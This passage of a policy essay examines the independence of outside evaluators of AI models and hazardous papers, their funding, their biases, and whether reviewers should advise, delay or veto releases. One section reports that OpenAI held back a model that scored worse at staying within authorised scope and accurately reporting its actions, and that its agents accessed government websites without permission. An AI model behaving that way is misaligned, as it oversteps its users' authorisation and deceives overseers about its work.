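- **Control of method and text** protects what an evaluator writes, but the company can limit the tests by giving little time or a version of the model with its safeguards on.
- **Limits on redaction** depend on the meaning of "confidential". A company could try to classify an embarrassing fact as a business secret, and readers would have no way to check.

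Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, also objects that AEF-1's employment check overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors to an evaluator may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He imagines a founder who gives his shares to his sister, leaves their AI company, and starts an evaluator with money from a charity belonging to one of the company's investors. His sister then offers him a well-paid job while he is evaluating the company.

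The example is far-fetched as a whole, but each part of it is plausible. Evaluators could easily address the conflict created by job offers by reporting any offer at once and agreeing not to join the company for a year. They can't fix their dependence on future access through their own policies, because the company controls that access.

The AI Evaluator Forum has since gone further in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. It says that evaluators who work inside an AI company should have no other significant commercial business with that company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that contracts could require evaluators to disclose professional and personal conflicts as well as financial ones, as auditing firms must. It warns that giving a company too much control over evaluators' notes and records could also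 undermine their independence.

### Refusing the money or pooling it

SecureBio takes no fee for some engagements, and METR has said that it accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. Evaluators that don't charge need other funding, and donors often have ties to AI as well. The Decoder reports that AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits, had raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of leading AI companies. Its founder, Miles Brundage, said these donors want more accountability. That may well be true, but employees often own shares in their companies, and they might give less to an auditor whose findings cost them a lot of money.

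Even companies that pay their evaluators recognize that this creates a conflict of interest. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and not depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to afford losing one client's evaluation fees, but it may want other business from that client, as Arthur Andersen did from Enron.

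Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the 2025 levels they cite, that is roughly $10 million to $50 million, close to what a large American company pays for a financial audit. The fund would choose and pay the assessors and rotate them after a set period. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum start the fund and that an independent non-profit run it. But contributions would be voluntary, so a company that disliked the results could stop paying.

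*Key Institutional Considerations* therefore proposes making payment into the fund a legal duty, as it is for the board that oversees American auditors. Companies would not help run the fund, and they could challenge the choice of an evaluator only by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. The fund would pay evaluators for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever they found. It would also keep a reserve for repeating disputed tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block the repeats. This proposal comes closest to the arrangement in Gujarat.

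A mandatory fund would still need a legal guarantee of access for evaluators, or companies could undermine the evaluations they had paid for by withholding it. Rotation would also require several qualified teams, which biosecurity may not have. The proposals are designed for AI systems rather than papers. Bids and allocation committees would take far too long for a manuscript due next month, though a fund could pay a group of vetted reviewers a retainer and assign papers to them at random.

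Governments have begun to address parts of this problem, with measures that concern AI models rather than papers. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 requiring large AI developers to have annual audits, starting in 2028, by auditors financially independent of them. California will certify independent evaluators but doesn't require any developer to use one. In June, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) asked experts what independence should mean for outside evaluators of the most powerful models.

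Public money already pays for some of the work. SecureBio has a contract from CAISI and, as part of a group led by the research organisation FAR.AI, a three-year contract from the European Commission. Public contracts make an evaluator less dependent on AI companies, but governments have interests of their own. The NSA, for example, both helps to secure encryption and works to break it.

### The bias towards alarm

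A reviewer can also have reasons to exaggerate danger. Biosecurity organisations attract more money when biological risks look serious, and researchers who have spent years warning about a threat may find it hard to conclude that a paper is harmless. Reviewers are also more likely to be blamed for approving a paper that later helps an attacker than for delaying a harmless one.

Bak-Coleman writes that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that gives heavily to reduce risks of human extinction. *Key Institutional Considerations* warns of a "monoculture" in which evaluators and AI company staff share social circles and ideas about risk. Such a group could be too lenient about a friend's model and too alarmed about the dangers it often discusses, and these errors wouldn't reliably cancel out.

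SecureBio has incentives to err in both directions. Its ties to OpenAI give it a reason to be lenient, but its detection division raises money to spot engineered pandemics, which is easier if AI models seem to bring such pandemics closer. The head of detection asked readers to report unfairly negative findings too, in case SecureBio overcorrected. When a critic urged him to put a call to slow AI development at the top of every SecureBio report, he agreed with the sentiment but refused because he thought it would lead people to dismiss the technical work.

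There seems to be little direct evidence that the experts who review AI models exaggerate the risks. Some of SecureBio's findings suggest the opposite. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its safeguards, had found a way past one DNA screening system, but added that the method was already known and would be inconvenient for an attacker. An organisation that wanted to frighten people could have left that out. But nobody appears to have compared the verdicts of reviewers with different funders on the same model or paper, so neither bias has been measured.

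The usual remedies work poorly here because selling shares doesn't change a reviewer's beliefs, and excluding everyone with a view about biological risk would leave almost nobody who understands it. *Key Institutional Considerations* recommends that evaluators receive no extra pay for finding more failures, which removes one incentive to exaggerate. In its letter, the forum asks companies to use several evaluators with different viewpoints and to let them publish their disagreements. For a hazardous paper, a lab could ask one reviewer to argue for publishing the disputed passage and another to argue for cutting it. This would take a few more hours of expert time and show the passage to more people, but the authors would see which claims held up against an informed objection.

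## Whether experts advise or decide

A lab that consults several reviewers has to turn their opinions into one decision and settle whether the reviewers can stop a release or only advise the people who can. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published rules on this for models. For papers, the evidence comes from a few cases, the best documented of which concerns influenza research from 2011.

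### Combining reviewers' opinions

James Diggans of Twist Bioscience said that reviewers of the paper on AI-redesigned toxins had widely varying opinions, each reflecting the reviewer's own tolerance for risk. He said the least risk-tolerant reviewers tended to have outsized influence, because authors keep removing information until everyone is satisfied. Diggans told the National Academies workshop that the field needed a shared vocabulary for information hazards and "more formal norms around how we draw lines".

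EvolutionaryScale's reviewers agreed more easily about its protein model ESM3. Nick Sofroniew thought this might be because the company had asked them to focus on concrete, immediate risks rather than hypothetical ones. That instruction gave the reviewers the same question, but it also excluded the hypothetical risks, which experts disagree about most. Scientists who commented on the AI-designed viruses, for example, differed largely because some were thinking about future models. Nobody can withdraw model weights once they are released, so later risks may be the important ones, and the reviewers' agreement is only modest evidence that the release was safe.

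The rule for combining reviewers' opinions can matter as much as the opinions themselves. For example, five reviewers might read a paper that consists of a main result, a dataset, a method and some code. All five would publish the result, but one would cut the dataset, three would cut the method and four would cut the code. If the authors cut everything that any reviewer objects to, they publish only the result. If the majority decides, they publish the result and the dataset. If one reviewer decides, they could publish anything from the result alone to the whole paper, depending on how cautious that reviewer is.

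These rules also lead to different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer objects to 10% of harmless passages and 60% of dangerous ones, and judges independently of the others.

| Who can have a passage cut | Harmless passages cut | Dangerous passages cut |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, acting alone | 10% | 60% |
| A majority of five | 1% | 68% |
| Any one of five | 41% | 99% |

If any one reviewer can cut a passage, the panel catches nearly all the dangerous passages but also cuts many harmless ones, and it cuts more of them as it grows. A panel of ten would cut 65% of the harmless passages. The rates are made up, and real reviewers share some blind spots, so the actual differences are probably smaller.

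Majority voting also lets reviewers who don't know the subject overrule the one who does. On a panel of one virologist and four machine-learning researchers, the four can outvote the only person who understood the dangerous paragraph. It would make more sense to let any reviewer hold a passage temporarily, ask that reviewer for a written reason, and have a second specialist in the same field check the concern.

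It also helps to know why reviewers disagree. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* describes a group of evaluators from China, the European Union, the UK and the US, convened with help from the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The group plans an exercise in which participants receive the same finding about an AI model and decide what to do about safeguards, deployment and release. The exercise will then separate three possible causes of disagreement: participants interpret the evidence differently, imagine different attackers and settings, or have different thresholds for acting.

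The exercise concerns models but would work equally well for a manuscript. Reviewers who disagree about the evidence can look for more of it. If they agree that a paper carries a small risk but disagree about whether to accept that risk, more evidence may not help, and someone with authority has to decide. The working group will not make such release decisions for its members.

### Who has the final say at the AI companies

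At OpenAI, even the in-house safety experts only advise. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members are internal safety leaders, examines whether a model's safeguards are good enough. It then makes recommendations, such as approving deployment, running more tests or strengthening protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, company leaders "can approve or reject these recommendations", and a board committee oversees their decisions.

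Outside experts have even less influence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) states that the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts in relevant domains", partly to help its Safety Advisory Group assess a proposed deployment. If OpenAI decides to ask, an outside virologist might therefore advise a group that itself advises the leadership. OpenAI published the framework in May to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and Europe, so the clause probably reflects what its lawyers think those laws require.

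Anthropic gives outsiders a larger public role but no power to stop a release. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8, the company publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Its own specialists draft the report, and the company "will usually also seek feedback from trusted external parties with relevant expertise". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what to deploy.

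The policy makes one exception. If Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because other companies' models already create much of the risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. Both are governing bodies rather than panels of virologists or cryptographers.

Anthropic also has a more formal outside review, in which reviewers receive a nearly complete version of the risk report and write a public opinion on its reasoning. They can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct. According to Anthropic (2026), the trust gained the power in April to request such a review and approve the reviewers.

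These are good terms for an independent critic, but the criticism may come late. The chief executive and the officer approve the report before it goes to the board and the trust. The outside reviewers receive it within a week of those two bodies, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. The report covers models already on sale. Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment and hopes the outside review will be finished before the board and the trust see the report.

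The rules for when this review is required also leave a gap for biology. Unless the trust asks for a review, Anthropic must get one only if the public report omits important information and covers a "highly capable" model. Anthropic defines such a model by its ability to automate or greatly accelerate research, chiefly research on AI. A model that could replace scarce weapons specialists would not need a review for that reason alone.

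At Google DeepMind, an internal body called the Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026). The company's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated April 17, requires a safety case before a model's general release, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by an outside organisation, ConductAtlas. A safety case is an argument that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level, and a corporate governance body has to approve it. Google DeepMind is vaguer about the role of outsiders, saying on its web page *Frontier Safety* that it will "involve external parties to help inform and guide the approach" where this is "required or appropriate".

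Frontier Risk's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the framework's governance section thin and objects that the company still relies on its own judgement. The criticism is fair, and most of it applies to OpenAI too.

All of these rules govern models. Neither OpenAI's governance framework nor Anthropic's policy contains a procedure for deciding whether to publish a paper. The closest provision is in Anthropic's policy, under which outside reviewers assess whether the company's cuts to its risk report were reasonable. Because the company may make some of those cuts for public safety, this is a hazard review of a document, but the reviewers can only comment on the cuts, not decide them.

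Company leaders have the final say over models, so they probably also have it over papers. The little that is known about individual papers is consistent with this. Microsoft's team listened to conflicting advice about the toxin paper and made its own decision, subject to the journal's approval. Anthropic has not said who approved its cryptography papers.

### The influenza papers of 2011

The best-known test of expert advice on hazardous papers comes from virology rather than AI. In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu. They had modified the virus to spread through the air between ferrets, which often stand in for humans in influenza studies. The NSABB, the US government's advisory board on dual-use biology, recommended that the journals leave out details of the methods.

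The journals published both papers in full in 2012. Michael Imperiale, who was on the board at the time, recalls in the National Academies' *Potential Solutions and Considerations for Implementation* (2025) that the journals, the authors and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) did not follow the original advice. A World Health Organization panel had supported full publication because of the research's value to public health.

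The board had also changed its mind by the time the papers appeared. In March 2012 it reviewed revised manuscripts and supported publishing Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. If approval had required a unanimous vote, the six dissenters would have blocked Fouchier's paper.

The reversal shows a risk of making experts' decisions binding. The board's members were well qualified, but within about four months most of them went from recommending cuts to accepting publication. If their first opinion had been binding, the authors would have needed a way to get the board to reconsider.

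The original advice was also hard to carry out. Cutting the methods made sense only if scientists preparing for a pandemic could still get them, and nobody had a working system for vetting those scientists and sending them the details. The non-profit IBBIS now provides such a system for the toxin data. An advisory board whose recommendation depends on controlled access will have more influence if a system for providing that access already exists.

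The Dutch authorities treated Fouchier's manuscript as an export of sensitive technology and required him to get a licence before he sent it to the journal for publication. They granted it in April 2012. The requirement gave government officials, rather than a panel of virologists, a legal veto over a scientific paper.

### A journal committee that has never rejected a paper

After the influenza controversy, the American Society for Microbiology set up a Responsible Publications Committee for its journals. Editors flag papers that contain worrying dual-use research, and a diverse group of experts gives them extra review and discusses them in depth.

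As of the 2025 workshop, the society had asked for changes to papers but had never rejected one on biosafety or biosecurity grounds. There are several possible explanations. The changes may have been enough to make every flagged paper acceptable. Scientists with more dangerous results may have sent them elsewhere or never written them up. The committee may also have been too lenient. It would help to know how many papers the committee considered, what it asked authors to remove, and whether any authors withdrew their papers instead.

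Authors have reason to follow the committee's requests because the journals can refuse to publish their papers. But authors can keep submitting a paper until a journal accepts it, as Imperiale pointed out. Several workshop participants said that industry researchers have limited incentives to publish in traditional journals and more freedom over how they release their work. A committee like the microbiologists' would therefore have little power over a company that posts a paper on its own website, unless the company itself had set up the committee and agreed to follow its decisions.

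### When advice has force

A journal can set conditions for publishing a paper, and these do not always favour secrecy. *Science* wanted more detail in the toxin paper, while some of the experts Microsoft consulted wanted less.

Data repositories can also refuse material. Jennifer Gibson of Dryad, a repository for research data from all fields, told the workshop that its staff check every submission for sensitive content. If they decide not to publish something, they refer the authors to a repository with more restricted access. This is a sensible model for datasets that accompany AI papers, although Gibson was describing data curators rather than biosecurity specialists.

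Funders can intervene before anyone has a result to publish, as the NIH did with its July 2026 policy against experiments that make biological agents more harmful. Even a binding rule like this depends on expert opinion. Zimmer reports that it restricts computer-based work only if that work involves "an entity of concern", so somebody has to decide whether a virus generated by a model counts as one.

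A funder's rule mainly affects people who need its money. It could apply to an AI company's academic partners, but probably not to research the company funds itself.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative launched the Bio Funders Compact in 2024 to bring private money under similar checks. The compact encourages governments, foundations and venture capitalists to review biosafety and biosecurity before they fund a project. Its founding signatories included the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development. Jamie Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative said the signatories had increasingly turned their attention to AI models and their release. Venture capitalists are the most interesting group because they can put conditions on a start-up that isn't seeking journal publication or public grants.

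European law requires the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce biological risks. A voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply. Companies that sign it are expected to use independent outside evaluators unless their model is similar to one already judged safe or they search for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one. Because of the second exception, the shortage of experts could let some companies forgo outside evaluation.

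*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that the rules leave developers considerable discretion. Companies use different methods and baselines, so regulators struggle to compare their evaluations. Regulators also know little about what a company does when its evaluators find something worrying.

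GovAI recommends that each company commit in advance to a specific response for each level of dangerous ability. This would give expert findings more force without giving the experts a veto, because an evaluator would decide only whether a model had reached a level, and the company's own rule would determine the response. Such rules would be harder to write for papers, which have no test scores and differ in the hazards they pose. A lab could still adopt simple rules, such as withholding the details of an unpatched flaw in widely used software until an agreed date.

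Government requests can work even without clear legal force. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly paused research on encryption when the US National Security Agency asked them to. Microsoft kept the toxin finding confidential after a White House official advised it to. The NSABB, also a government body, gave formal, public advice in 2011, but the papers still appeared in full.

Leverage and timing probably explain the different outcomes better than legal status does. A company that sells to the government or expects new regulation has strong reasons to cooperate with an intelligence agency. It is also easier to persuade people to postpone an unsubmitted paper than to cut one that the whole field is already arguing about.

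### On whose advice OpenAI held back a model

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's own researchers had raised the security concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this ability against unauthorised behaviour.

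Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the model did worse than its predecessor in two internal evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the scope its user had authorised and whether it accurately reported its actions. Neither account credits an outside expert. The halt is therefore evidence that OpenAI's staff can get a release stopped, at least when the leadership agrees with them. It is only weak evidence about biosecurity or cybersecurity reviewers, because the problem was the model's own conduct rather than anything it could teach an attacker.

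The timing also favoured caution. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Staff might have had less success raising the same concerns at another time.

Press accounts differ on whether OpenAI delayed the model or dropped it. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company chose not to release it, while Kanchwala describes a cancellation. The model was due in October, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, so the wait for a new flagship was only a few weeks longer. The episode is therefore a fairly mild test of how much the company would sacrifice on its researchers' advice.

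An earlier slowdown also began with OpenAI's own tests. In August the company said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in GPT-6 Astra, the model before GPT-6.1. It expanded safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also mentions a "blocking" alignment evaluation, which the model must pass before staff can use it.

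OpenAI eventually released GPT-6 Astra, which Transformer, an AI policy publication, described as a model that researchers cannot understand or confidently control. The company strengthened its protections first, but its leadership decided both to release this model and to hold back the next one, and outsiders had no formal say in either decision.

Outside experts also had a clear effect on an OpenAI model when SecureBio reported missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra and the company corrected them. SecureBio had no veto and did not need one, because the fix took little effort and did not require delaying the launch.

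Several academics welcomed the September halt but did not want such decisions left to the company. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said the choice "should not solely depend on the company's voluntary process" and called for independent oversight. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to set enforceable limits. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail and found it peculiar that anyone would debate withholding it.

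The comparison with brakes works best for faults that a test can demonstrate. Reviewers of a hazardous paper rarely have such a test, so giving them a veto is harder to justify.

### The case for a veto

The main argument for a binding veto is that a company has money at stake and a reviewer ideally does not. A company can overrule advisory experts when following their advice would be expensive, so they may have the least influence when the decision matters most. A veto also gives authors a reason to take early objections seriously, because they know the reviewer can stop the paper.

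A lab can also publish a wrongly blocked paper later but cannot recall a published one, which is a reason to side with the reviewer when the two sides are about equally confident.

Anthropic accepts part of the argument. It recommends in its policy that third parties ultimately judge whether the leading developers' safety arguments are adequate. It is unwilling to follow all of its industry-wide recommendations on its own, because the world might be less safe if one company stopped building models while less careful rivals continued. This reasoning applies less to papers, since withholding one does little to weaken a company's competitive position. A lab could give outsiders a veto over its hazardous papers without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

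### The case against it

Giving outside experts a veto could make decisions less accountable. A chief executive answers to a board, and sometimes to regulators and courts. Outside experts are often anonymous, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's working group does not publish its membership list. If an unnamed reviewer stopped a paper for reasons too sensitive to print, the public could not tell whether the decision was wise, biased or mistaken.

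Reviewers with a veto would probably also be too cautious, since approving a harmful paper brings more blame than blocking a useful one. Diggans saw the most cautious reviewers prevail even without a formal veto. The invented figures for five and ten reviewers suggest that giving every member of a large panel a veto would make this worse.

The strongest objection to letting experts decide on papers is that a specialist in biological weapons can judge whether a method would help an attacker, but may not know how much it would help people who make vaccines. The World Health Organization's panel gave public health more weight than the NSABB had at first. Much of the AI research that needs a hazard review also warns of weaknesses in safeguards or screening. If a cautious reviewer suppressed the warning, the people who could fix the weakness might never hear of it.

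Giving experts the final decision might also lead labs to consult them less. In most countries, companies don't have to show their papers to outside experts, so some labs would consult later, ask narrower questions, or not ask at all. Some experts would also refuse the job because they would be responsible for the outcome, and the field has few experts to spare.

### Giving reviewers the power to delay

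A temporary hold would keep most of the advantages of a veto. Any qualified reviewer could stop a paper for, say, 60 days by giving a written reason. During that time a second specialist would check the objection, and the authors could propose a smaller cut. If the reviewer still objected, the lab could publish only after a named executive explained the decision to the board in writing. The reviewer could say publicly that they had objected, without revealing the dangerous part.

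This arrangement lets the experts decide whether a passage would help an attacker, which is the question they are best able to answer. The company still has to weigh the benefits and take responsibility. A sixty-day wait is acceptable for most papers, but it would be too long if attackers were already exploiting a flaw, and defenders would then need a faster private warning.

Holding back a model would hurt a company more than holding back a paper, because a two-month delay can erase much of its lead. Companies would resist such a hold, so regulators would probably have to impose it. For models, it seems better to agree beforehand which test results require which response, as GovAI recommends, and to let outside evaluators decide whether a model has reached those results.

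A hold would do little to stop a company determined to publish, which could wait 60 days, write a short explanation and release everything. If the risk is catastrophic and the second specialist agrees with the first, there is a good case for a longer block that only an outside body can lift. That body would need experts on the benefits as well as the harms, and a deadline for reconsidering the block, since the NSABB changed its mind within a few months.
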